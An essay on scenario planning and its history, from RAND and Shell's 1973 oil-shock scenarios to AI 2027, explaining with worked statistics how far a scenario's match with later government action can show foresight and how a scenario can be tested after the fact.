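# Can scenario exercises anticipate how societies govern powerful technologies?

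## What scenario exercises are and what they claim

A scenario is a written account of how a future could unfold, with causes and consequences. Its authors usually present it as possible, not certain. A scenario exercise is any organised effort to write, discuss or play out such accounts. American defence planners developed the practice in the early Cold War, the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and governments, companies and universities now use it to think about energy, public health and new technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a common subject. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched a decade of computing papers and found 59 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

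Scenario exercises often describe how parliaments, regulators, courts and companies respond to a technology, as well as the technology itself. When something similar happens later, readers sometimes credit the writers with foresight. Judging whether they deserve it takes some care, because people use "scenario" for work that commits its writers to very different claims.

### The forms a scenario exercise takes

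In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) gathered 405 passages containing "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" from the literature on scenario planning, kept the 77 that worked as definitions, and grouped their most frequent words. They concluded that a scenario is about the future, concerns outside forces its users do not control, is possible and plausible, is told as a story, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different scenarios. They searched mainly the literature of the intuitive logics school, which developed around Shell, so the requirement that scenarios come in sets probably reflects that school's habits more than everyday usage.

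Suppose that in 2026 researchers write a scenario in which an AI system running a regional power grid makes a switching error in 2029 and blacks out four cities for two days. Within a year, under pressure from angry voters, parliament passes a law that forbids companies to run AI in power networks without a licence. If the researchers publish this story alone, with a date for each step, it is a single-path scenario. *AI 2027*, a widely read storyline about advanced AI, comes close to this form because it follows one dated path into late 2027 before splitting into two endings. If the researchers publish the blackout story with two others, one in which grid companies adopt AI without mishap and one in which the public rejects it, they have made a scenario set. Sets usually contain three to five scenarios and normally don't include probabilities. A single-path scenario doesn't meet the last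 part of Spaniol and Rowland's definition because it stands alone, though most readers would still call it a scenario.

In a tabletop game, players take the roles of governments, companies or others and decide how to respond to a crisis that the organisers describe. Their decisions determine what happens next. For example, an official, a grid engineer and an AI executive might spend an afternoon on the first two days of a blackout, with the official choosing whether to order a shutdown.

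A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event happens by a certain date, for example a 10 per cent chance that the country enacts a licensing law for AI in power networks before 2031. It contains no story or causes. Anyone with enough forecasts from the same source can score them, which is much harder to do with stories.

Scenarios also differ in purpose. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) use a common division into predictive scenarios (what will happen?), explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can we reach a target?). Their own exercise was explorative. They asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union to each write a story of about 300 words on the harm that generative AI could do to the news five years in the future. The stories had to be creative, specific, believable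 and plausible, but the participants did not have to think them likely.

### From the Air Force to Shell to governments

Histories of the method usually begin with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Kahn wrote out step by step how the United States and the Soviet Union might arrive at nuclear war, so that officers could see how different sequences of events led to different outcomes, some much worse than others. The humorist Leo Rosten apparently suggested the name "scenario", a term from the film business, and Kahn is said to have liked it because it stressed storytelling over forecasting. Kahn called his scenarios strictly hypothetical, and *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) points out that he saw no use for probabilities in them.

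Tabletop games also have roots at RAND. DeWeerd's *Political-Military Scenarios* (1967) described the scenario as the background for defence planners' war games. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists had each built a political game during the 1950s, and according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), they disagreed about the purpose of such games. The mathematicians hoped that quantitative methods could make international politics predictable, while the social scientists saw politics as an art and used their game to study intuition and judgement.

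In 1967, Shell began a study of the year 2000. Two of its planners, Edward Newland and Henk Alkema, sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, according to the Harvard Business Review (2013). The work is most associated with Pierre Wack, an economist from Shell's French company who ran the business environment division from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985) explained in *Scenarios* that his team took the oil-exporting countries one at a time and asked how large each country's reserves were and how much extra income its economy could usefully spend. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend, which gave it good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink relative to its output, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher production. Demand kept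 rising, and most producers would reach the technical limit of their capacity by 1976.

In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top management. Three contained a serious disruption of oil supply and differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem. The other three avoided the disruption, and Wack's team designed them largely to show how much luck that would take. One needed three "miracles" at once: huge oil discoveries everywhere, exporters happy to sell without limit, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo on Western countries that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and the price of crude oil rose from about $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks.

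Wack later briefed the British prime minister, Edward Heath, and the US State Department, and over the next two decades the method spread into government. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, single out the workshops at Mont Fleur in South Africa, where experienced Shell planners helped political and economic leaders discuss the country's future as apartheid was ending. Singapore's government took up scenario planning with Shell's help. In a film on Shell's website, Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, credits the company with a critical role in the early years. The philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger founded a separate French school in the late 1950s. His followers held that good planning leads people to act now to prepare for the future, and by the mid-1960s they were applying the idea to education, the environment and city planning.

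### The claim that scenarios are not predictions

Kahn's disclaimer has become standard. Shell's website describes its scenarios as "absolutely not predictions" and adds that all scenarios are likely to be wrong in one way or another. In a cautionary note, Shell also tells investors not to rely on them, so the disclaimer protects the company as well as describing the method. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016), an academic paper with no company to protect, also calls scenario planning "explicitly not about prediction".

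There is a decent argument against grading each scenario in a set as a forecast. A forecaster tries to find the most likely future, whereas a scenario writer includes unlikely futures on purpose, to stretch the reader's sense of what could happen, and would be marked down for doing so. *The Use of Scenarios*, a Hudson Institute text by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, values plausibility but advises against keeping to the most probable situations, because real history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible.

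Practitioners say that scenarios are not predictions, yet they claim to have anticipated events when a scenario comes true. Shell (2013), a book marking forty years of the company's scenarios, has a chapter on its "1973 oil shock scenario success" and states that the work helped the company anticipate the second oil shock of 1979 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The same passage insists that the scenarios "were never absolute predictions or forecasts". The management magazine strategy+business also credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors in advance to the oil market's collapse in 1986 and the rise of Muslim radicalism. A Polytechnique Insights article is titled *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, but its text explains that Wack never aimed to predict the future.

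Some of these claims are very loose. Shell says its planners could not have given the date of the 2011 Arab Spring but had pointed to the conditions for revolt, such as young populations, unemployment and inflation. Many countries meet those conditions for decades without an uprising. Misses get less attention. In the film on Shell's website, Napier Collyns, co-founder of the consultancy Global Business Network, says that even the most interesting scenarios of ten or fifteen years earlier had not really considered how oil and gas production later developed, with shale at its centre. The anniversary book has no chapter on this miss. If hits count as successes and misses are excused because scenarios are not predictions, no outcome can count against the method. Bradfield and colleagues, who favour scenario planning, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's complaint that consultants, when pressed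 for proof, had offered only self-promoting anecdotes, and add that this was still so when they wrote.

Wack in effect made a forecast, though he did not measure his success by it. He described the A family of 1972 scenarios as the most likely outcome. By 1973 his team regarded the disruption as certain, though they did not know how soon it would come or how high prices would go, and they labelled the scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years later "phantom" scenarios. Wack wanted to change managers' picture of the world, and by that standard he judged the 1972 scenarios a disappointment, because in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. Shell's book, by contrast, says the company's decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst".

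### Four things a scenario can get right

People disagree partly because they treat a scenario as a single claim that is either right or wrong. A scenario about how a technology is governed makes at least four claims, and the blackout story contains all of them.

One part of the scenario is a technical event in which an AI system makes a switching error and four cities lose power. If this happens in 2029, the researchers were right about the event, whatever parliament does next.

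A scenario can also be right or wrong about the type of institutional response, meaning what a government, regulator, court, international body or company does about a technology, such as a law, a ban, a pause, an inquiry, an agreement or a new agency. The researchers described a licensing law. If the government only opens a public inquiry, they got the event right but the response wrong.

A scenario can also get the timing wrong. Parliament might pass exactly the law the researchers described, but four years after the blackout instead of one. Commentators tend to forgive this kind of error, but a power company that had spent heavily to prepare for licensing in 2030 would not.

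The reason for the response is the easiest part of a scenario to overlook. Suppose the blackout happens and the licensing law follows within the year, but the blackout hardly figured in the debate, and large suppliers of grid software had lobbied for licences because their smaller rivals could not afford them. The researchers would have correctly predicted every event an observer could check, but been wrong about why the law passed. That mistake matters because readers who have learned that accidents produce licensing laws will expect one after the next accident too.

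Shell's 1972 scenarios had mixed results on these counts. Wack's team was right about the physical condition, a market running out of spare oil, and about the type of response, with exporting governments restricting supply and charging more. The timing was off by about two years, since the A family of scenarios placed the disruption at the renegotiation of an oil-price agreement in 1975. The team was perhaps half right about the reason. It had expected exporters to hold back oil out of long-term economic interest, but the embargo grew out of a war. The tight market helps explain why the embargo hurt so much, but not why Arab governments imposed it that October.

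### Why responses may be harder to foresee than technical trends

Wack distinguished what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", meaning events that have already occurred but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream some days later. Technical trends are often predetermined in this way, at least over a few years. The computing power AI companies will have next year depends largely on chips they have already ordered.

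Laws and bans are harder to predict than technology costs. Falling costs reflect the work of thousands of engineers and buyers, whose individual surprises tend to cancel out, while a licensing law may depend on one minister and a few committee members. Those few people act deliberately, and can bargain, stall or do the opposite of what observers expect. Bradfield and colleagues also cite the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that people act partly on their scientific knowledge, and that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it. Elections add further uncertainty, since a government that favours licensing can lose office three weeks before the vote, ending its bill.

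Responses can still be foreseen. Having few actors can even help, because an analyst can study each one's interests separately, as Wack's team did with the oil exporters. Institutions also schedule some decisions in advance, which can help an analyst anticipate their timing. That didn't help Shell, because the exporters acted before the renegotiation that everyone in the industry knew was set for 1975.

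Scenarios about governments also have a problem that river forecasts do not, because ministers can read a scenario and act on it. After Wack's presentation in 1972, Shell's management decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Had those governments cut consumption at once, as one of the B scenarios imagined, the disruption might have been milder and the A family might now look alarmist. Wack's team concluded in 1973 that governments would react only after the fact, which was itself a forecast of an institutional response. The blackout scenario has the same problem. A ministry that reads it might order grid companies to install manual overrides, which would prevent both the blackout and the licensing law that follows it. Or parliament might like the licensing scheme enough to copy the text.

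Any scenario exercise therefore raises three separate questions. The first is whether its statements match later events, under a stated rule for what counts as a match. The second is whether its authors had foresight, meaning they did better than they would have by luck or by following trends. The third is whether it was useful, meaning someone prepared or decided better because of it. The copied law would be a match that did not result from foresight. The manual overrides would show that the exercise was useful, even though nobody would learn whether the researchers were right about the blackout.

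## What a match can prove, in theory

A scenario can match later events because its authors understood something or because they were lucky. To tell these apart, a reader needs to estimate how often luck alone would produce an equally good match. For a handful of policy claims, this calculation takes only a few lines, and it shows that a match is weaker evidence of understanding than most readers would expect.

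### How often luck produces a match

Suppose four research teams each publish a scenario in 2026 about how their country will govern AI in power networks by 2031, and each scenario makes ten policy claims. One claim might be that parliament passes a licensing law, another that the energy regulator orders manual overrides. Suppose also that each claim has a base rate of 20 per cent, meaning that events of its type happen that often regardless of what the team knows. A team with no insight will get two claims right on average but will sometimes do much better.

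The chance that the first four claims come true and the other six fail is 0.2⁴ × 0.8⁶, or about 0.0004. There are 210 equally likely ways to choose which four of the ten come true, so the chance of exactly four hits is 210 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8⁶, or about 8.8 per cent. The same formula, called the binomial formula, gives 10.7 per cent for no hits, 26.8 for one, 30.2 for two and 20.1 for three. These add up to about 88 per cent, which leaves about 12 per cent for four or more hits.

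So a single team without any insight will get at least four claims out of ten right about one time in eight. The chance that four such teams all fall short is 0.88⁴, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets four or more right. With forty published scenarios, the chance that all fall short is only about 0.6 per cent, and on average nearly five will have four or more hits. A journalist who writes about the most accurate of the forty in 2031 will therefore almost always have an apparent success to report, even if none of the teams had any insight.

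These sums assume that the claims are independent, meaning that one coming true makes no other more or less likely, but policy claims are usually linked. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious blackout. If it happens, each of the ten claims has a 60 per cent chance of coming true, because an angry parliament does many things at once. If it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each claim still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance of four or more hits rises from 12 to 20 per cent. The chance of eight or more rises far more, from about 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 30. A team with eight hits in this example has got one thing right, the blackout, and most of the rest followed from it.

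The chance that at least one scenario does well also depends on how similar the scenarios are. If all four teams wrote the same scenario, the chance would fall from 40 per cent to 12. If the scenarios were so different that no two could both do well, it would rise to about 48 per cent. People who write a set of scenarios try to make them differ, so the chance should be nearer the higher figure.

### The likelihood ratio

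How strongly a result suggests that the authors had foresight depends on both how often authors with foresight would get it and how often luck would produce it. So if luck produces a result 12 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that the authors had foresight with 88 per cent probability. The likelihood ratio compares the two cases by dividing the probability of the result if the authors had foresight by its probability if they had none.

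Someone therefore has to choose a hit rate that would count as foresight. Suppose skilled authors make claims that come true 40 per cent of the time, twice the base rate. Their chance of exactly four hits in ten is 210 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or 25.1 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for unskilled authors, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1.

| Hits out of ten | Unskilled authors (20% each) | Skilled authors (40% each) | Likelihood ratio |
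|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 4.0% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 12.1% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.5% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 25.1% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 20.1% | 7.6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 16.6% | 26 |

A ratio of 2.8 is some evidence, but not much. A reader who believed beforehand that one team in ten had this kind of skill started with odds of 1 to 9. Four hits raise the odds to 2.8 to 9, a probability of about 24 per cent. Three hits should barely change the reader's opinion, even though an unskilled team averages fewer than three.

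The ratio can also be calculated claim by claim. Each hit doubles it, because skilled authors hit 40 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 20 per cent. Each miss multiplies it by three quarters, because skilled authors miss 60 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 80 per cent. Anyone who remembers the four hits and forgets the six misses will get 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, when the full record supports only 2.8 to 1. This can happen without any dishonesty. A reader who knows Shell's scenarios only through the company's anniversary book, which has no chapter on shale, will overrate them.

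### Choosing the winner afterwards

Even the 2.8 applies only if the reader chose the team before seeing the results. Suppose instead that the reader looks at all four scenarios in 2031, finds that the best has four hits, and wonders whether one of the teams was skilled. The best score will be exactly four about 28 per cent of the time if none of the teams was skilled, and about 31 per cent of the time if one was. The ratio is 1.1 to 1, so the result is almost no evidence of skill. With forty scenarios, a best score of four or more is almost certain whether or not one team is skilled, and the ratio is practically 1.

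With four teams to choose from, there are four chances for a good record to arise by luck, so the record that made a reader pick the best team can't also be evidence of its foresight. The reader has to check claims that played no part in the choice, such as the team's next ten. If it gets four of those right, the 2.8 is genuine. Very few scenario authors publish enough for anyone to do this, which is one reason a reputation for foresight can rest for decades on a single famous hit.

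### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Many readers judge a single-path scenario as a whole story, but a story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that the whole story happens is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

This follows from the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment on this rule with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the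 probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely, because it is a special case of the first, but the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the suspension with an invasion and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

The two psychologists traced the error to the causal link. An invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, and people judge how well it explains the break instead of how likely both events are. In another problem, 58 per cent of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers asked about one man's heart attack and the age of a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29 per cent. Scenario writers are taught to supply causes, so a well-written scenario may lead its readers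 into this error.

A sceptic could object that the forecasters in the second group weren't being irrational, because the reminder of Poland gave them information that the first group didn't have. The objection has some merit, but it only moves the fault to the first group, since professionals who estimate the chance of a diplomatic break ought to think of Poland unprompted. The sceptic also can't explain the result by supposing that the first group took the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the two statements, so the first group had no statement about an invasion to contrast with its own.

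Tversky and Kahneman also found that fewer people make the error when they break the problem up. When respondents answered the heart attack question in percentages, 65 per cent gave the narrower group a higher figure than the wider one. When they estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent did. When they also estimated beforehand how many of the 100 were over 55, 11 per cent did. Someone judging how likely a scenario is should therefore give each step a probability before reading the story through.

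The whole story has an 11 per cent chance, but its ending can be more likely than that. Parliament could pass a licensing law after a blackout, after a lobbying campaign or because a neighbouring country had one, and a story follows only one of these routes. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities by scenario favours outcomes that come from a chain of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely.

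Writers of single-path scenarios know about the problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that he and his colleagues wanted specific hypotheses even if each was unlikely. For example, they had to pick a particular set of goals for their fictional AI, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

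Scenario writers also could not simply write down the most likely event for each month. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a story built this way will never include it, yet there is a 52 per cent chance of at least one such event over two years. A story made only of likely steps can therefore be unlikely as a whole.

The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to come true by luck, and the stronger the evidence of foresight if it does. Ten hits out of ten independent claims would be very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1. But detailed scenarios almost never come true step by step, and the cases that people celebrate are nearly always partial matches.

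### Vague wording and hindsight

The argument so far assumes that a reader can tell a hit from a miss and knows the base rate. Vague wording makes both harder. "The government will tighten its oversight of AI" is much vaguer than "by the end of 2030 parliament will ban the unlicensed use of AI in power networks", and most governments will do something that fits the first sentence. If unskilled authors would be right 90 per cent of the time with such a claim and skilled ones 95 per cent, a hit gives a ratio of about 1.06 to 1. Vague wording also lets people reinterpret a claim after the event, because an inquiry, a new code of practice or a ministerial speech could all count as tighter oversight.

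Precise claims are risky to make because they can be publicly shown to be wrong. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has stood by its claim that only 4 per cent of people will name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027. Because that claim gives a number, a source and a date, it will be easy to check. A forecast can also be too precise. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a prediction of inflation between 6 and 9 per cent may be more valuable than one between 3 and 12, although the second is more likely to be right. They described a good forecast as a compromise between a single figure that is sure to be wrong and a range too wide to be useful.

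The base rate is harder to protect, because people estimate it after they know what happened. They are then prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published 1975) describes an early experiment on this bias that used President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow.

Before the trips, students in three classes at Israeli universities estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme. The students didn't know they would be asked about their answers again. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers gave them the same list in a different order and asked them to repeat their original probabilities, or, if they had forgotten, to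 reconstruct what they would have said on the eve of the trip. The researchers then asked which outcomes the students believed had happened. Just under 120 students completed both rounds.

About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to outcomes they believed had happened. The bias was weaker for things that had not happened, where 57 per cent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had. For outcomes believed to have happened, 67 per cent of students showed the bias after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, but the groups were small and the difference is on the border of statistical significance.

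As far as the students knew, about 10 per cent of the outcomes they had originally given no chance happened, as did 16 per cent of those they had put at 5 per cent. But hardly any of the outcomes they remembered rating below 30 per cent had happened.

The study had weaknesses. Only 53 per cent of those who made the first set of predictions were in class for the second round, so the researchers had to post questionnaires to the rest. The subjects were students, and probably few of them had much at stake. However, people who had made no predictions, and only said afterwards what they would have predicted, showed roughly the same pattern. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thought the finding fitted intelligence work, where analysts seldom look surprised, or let themselves look surprised, by the events they follow.

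It can be reasonable to raise the estimate of an event's probability after it happens. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue on the fifth is 50 per cent. If the fifth ball is blue, an observer should conclude that blue was a little more likely all along. In the same way, when a government passes a licensing law, observers learn something about how ready it was to pass one. This reasoning can't justify the students' mistake, which was to misremember their own forecasts.

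Hindsight bias affects the scenario's authors and its readers differently. Authors may sincerely recall expecting the licensing law when they had included it as one possibility among several. Readers may feel that the law was always coming, and so deny the authors credit they deserve. Suppose the true base rate was 20 per cent and readers in 2031 remember it as 30. Four hits in ten then give a ratio of only about 1.25 to 1, when the correct figure is 2.8 to 1. The best protection is to write down the base rates before the events. Where nobody did, a retrospective test has to recover them some other way.

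### Scenarios that change what they describe

A scenario can also come true because people read it. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is insolvent and make it insolvent by withdrawing their money. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on its orbit.

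*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) sets two conditions for using the term. A belief must lead people to act in a way that makes it true, and at least some of those involved must wrongly think that it was correct from the start. By this standard, a parliament that knowingly copies a licensing scheme from a scenario is following a recommendation rather than fulfilling a prophecy. It would be closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy if grid companies read the blackout scenario, concluded that licensing was inevitable and pressed parliament for a mild version while they still could. Parliament would then pass it, and commentators would praise the researchers for predicting it.

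To tell a self-fulfilling scenario from a correct forecast, Biggs asks what would have happened if the belief had been different. If the companies would have lobbied for a liability law had the scenario described one instead of licensing, the scenario caused the match. If parliament would have passed licensing regardless, the forecast was correct. Psychologists can sometimes settle this by experiment. Researchers have told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had exceptional promise, and then compared those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. Nobody can choose at random which parliaments read a scenario. The nearest substitute is to check whether the same law appeared in countries where hardly anyone had read the scenario, but that comparison is weak because countries copy each other's laws.

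Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", a belief that leads people to act so that it turns out false. Warnings can work this way, as with the ministry whose manual overrides prevent the blackout. A scenario that causes its own match would have succeeded without foresight, and one that prevents its own match would have failed even with it, so in terms of the likelihood ratio neither result is strong evidence about foresight. Both effects need readers with power. Most scenarios have few, though the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, mentioned that even the US vice president, JD Vance, claimed to have read that one. But a politician can read a scenario without acting on it, so anyone who excuses a miss on this ground should be able to name the decision that the scenario changed.

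### The coverage defence

Supporters of scenario sets have a good reply to much of this. When scenario writers produce a set of four, they claim only that the four together span the range of what could happen, so that readers will find something like the real future among them. One match in four is therefore the expected result, and the three misses don't count against the set. On this view, picking the best-matching scenario afterwards is how a set works.

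The defence answers the complaint about the three failures, but if the set was bound to contain a match, the match is no evidence that the scenario writers knew which future was coming. They can still claim that they judged the range of possible futures well, which can be tested by asking how much of that range the set leaves out.

A set of scenarios that leaves nothing out cannot fail, so its success is no evidence of foresight. Suppose an outsider's best estimate, made before the events, is that the real future has a 90 per cent chance of falling inside the set. Authors with perfect foresight would be right 100 per cent of the time, so the strongest evidence of foresight that a success can give is a ratio of 100 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1. If the estimate is only 30 per cent, a success can give up to about 3.3 to 1, and the authors run a serious risk of failing. Authors who want credit for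 coverage have to say in advance which futures they believe will not happen, or at least which ones they have left out.

If the rule for what counts as a match is generous enough, a few scenarios can match every possible outcome without anyone noticing. Suppose each of the four scenarios includes a yes or no answer to the same ten policy questions, which have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If a match requires at least eight correct answers, each scenario matches 56 combinations, and the four together cover at most 22 per cent of the total. If the threshold is six, each matches 386, and four scenarios that differ in the right way together match all 1,024, so at least one will have "broadly anticipated" whatever the government does. In practice some combinations are much more likely than others, so a fair test would weight them by probability, but a generous rule would still make matches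 too easy.

One set of scenarios gives little evidence, even when it leaves a lot out. A run of sets from the same authors could give more. If each set leaves out 30 per cent of the range of possible futures, ten in a row would all contain the real future by luck only about 3 per cent of the time. This test requires authors to publish what each set excludes, and somebody to record the failures as well as the successes.

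Half of Wack's 1972 scenarios contained an oil disruption and half did not, so the set covered both outcomes and deserves no credit for matching what happened in 1973. Wack does deserve credit for judging that the futures without a disruption were unlikely, because that judgement could have been wrong.

*AI 2027* has the opposite problem, because its two endings cover too little of the range of possible futures. Lifland told AXRP that it has two endings partly because a single one would have made the authors look more confident than they were. But both endings branch from a storyline in which AI reaches artificial general intelligence, roughly the level of top human experts in nearly all mental work, during 2027. According to Lifland, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought at publication that this was as likely to come after 2028 as before, and he later put the chance of its happening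 by the end of 2027 at about 20 per cent. That later estimate implies a chance of about 80 per cent that events would fall outside both endings. *AI 2027* never presented the pair as covering the range, so this is no criticism of it, but it does mean that the scenario's misses can't be excused by saying that the endings covered the range.

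## How a published scenario is tested after the fact

The calculations so far began with a list of claims, a number of hits and a base rate, but a published scenario comes with none of these. A tester has to extract the claims from the story, decide which came true and estimate how often they would have come true anyway. The tester usually works years later and knows the outcome, which can bias each decision for or against the scenario. A careful tester therefore settles as much as possible before looking at what happened.

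### Choosing the documents and listing the claims

The tester first selects scenarios by a rule that ignores how famous they are. For AI in power networks, the rule could be to include every scenario that a university or public agency published between 2024 and 2027. Scenarios that people still talk about are often famous for a correct prediction, so a sample of only those would make scenarios look more accurate than they are. Readers can often spot such a sample because it contains no obscure scenarios and the tester can't say how many others existed.

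The tester needs proof of when each document appeared and what it contained on that day. Authors revise web pages, publishers issue new editions and enthusiasts circulate altered copies. Without a dated copy, the tester may credit a scenario with a sentence added after the event. A quotation that appears only in recent copies is a warning sign.

Next, the tester splits the story into claims that could each turn out false. The sentence about the licensing law in the blackout scenario contains at least four: parliament passes a law, the law requires licences, it passes within a year, and public anger is the cause. A tester who leaves the sentence whole can count it as correct even if only one of these claims is right. Testers who make no list will quote the striking sentences and skip the dull ones, and two of them will find different numbers of claims in the same text. The list should also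 show which claims are linked.

### Scoring the claims

Before checking any outcome, the tester writes down what will count as a full match, a partial match and no match. For a scenario in which AI in power networks must be licensed, a licensing law could be a full match, a law that only requires companies to register such systems a partial match, and a public inquiry no match. Testers without a written rule tend to score more generously as results come in. This usually shows up as many partial matches that the summary counts as successes.

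A simple check is to score all the claims twice, counting partial matches first as hits and then as misses. If a team makes ten claims, with two full matches and two partial ones, four hits give the likelihood ratio of 2.8 to 1 worked out earlier, but two hits give 0.4 to 1, which is evidence against skill. When the conclusion changes like this, it depends more on how partial matches are counted than on the scenario.

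At least two people should score the claims separately and, as far as possible, blind. Judges will already know about major events such as COVID-19, but a tester can hide where each claim came from by removing titles and dates, mixing claims from several documents and adding some invented ones. A judge who finds matches for many of the invented claims is being too generous.

The tester should also report how often the judges agreed before they discussed their differences. Raw agreement can mislead because some of it would occur by chance. Suppose two judges each mark 40 of 50 claims as misses and 10 as hits, and agree on 80 per cent of the claims. If they had scored at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance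 that was possible. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

People who judge writing about the future often disagree with one another. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.24 among people who rated forecasters' written reasons. Their ratings rose strongly with the length of the text (a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. Rating an argument is harder than checking whether a law passed, but judges may well give a long, polished scenario the same undeserved credit, and nobody can detect the problem if there is only one judge.

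Timing needs a separate score because even an unlikely event becomes likely over a long enough period. An event with a 5 per cent chance each year has a 23 per cent chance of happening within five years and a 64 per cent chance within twenty. If a scenario has parliament passing a licensing law in 2030 and the law passes in 2040, the tester should record a match that came ten years late and compare it with the chance of such a law passing at any time over the whole period. When a summary reports a match without giving both the scenario's date and the actual date, the gap between them is often large.

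The tester also needs a baseline, because without one, predictions of things that were already under way when the scenario was written will look like insight. Where nobody wrote down base rates in advance, the best substitute is to count similar cases from before the scenario appeared. If 60 large blackouts hit comparable countries in the twenty years before publication, and 12 of them led to new licensing laws within five years, the base rate is 20 per cent. Somebody who hasn't read the scenario should choose the cases. The tester can also score the scenario's claims against neighbouring countries. If the claims fit those countries equally well, the scenario described a general trend.

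Finally, the tester counts the scenario's false claims and its omissions. The omissions need a separate list, because the existing one contains only claims taken from the scenario. Someone who hasn't read the scenario should write down the ten most important government decisions of the period, and the tester then counts how many of these the scenario contains. Without this step, a scenario that made three correct claims but omitted the period's main law would score 100 per cent.

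### A journal checks its own past

Barbosa, Lyra and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight to foresight*, carried out the first half of this procedure on the *European Journal of Futures Research*. They used software to search all 203 articles that the journal published from 2013 to 2022 for a date, a phrase such as "by 2050" and an expected event. After they removed duplicates and false finds by hand, 214 dated statements from 53 articles remained, and 52 of the statements predicted events by the end of 2023. They looked up what had happened in each of these cases, using official statistics where possible and academic papers or news reports otherwise.

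They decided not to judge whether each event had occurred, because events in this field often unfold slightly differently than expected, so there is no figure for the share that came true. They wrote only that a few events happened exactly as expected, many went some way towards the expected result, another large group did not happen, and a few turned out the opposite way.

Printing each claim next to its outcome lets readers see how much the share of correct claims depends on the error allowed. One article predicted that 70 per cent of the world's population would own a smartphone in 2020, and the figure was 66 per cent. Another predicted that China would produce 19 per cent of world output, and it produced 17 per cent. Both predictions count as correct if the rule allows an error of five percentage points, but not if it requires an exact match.

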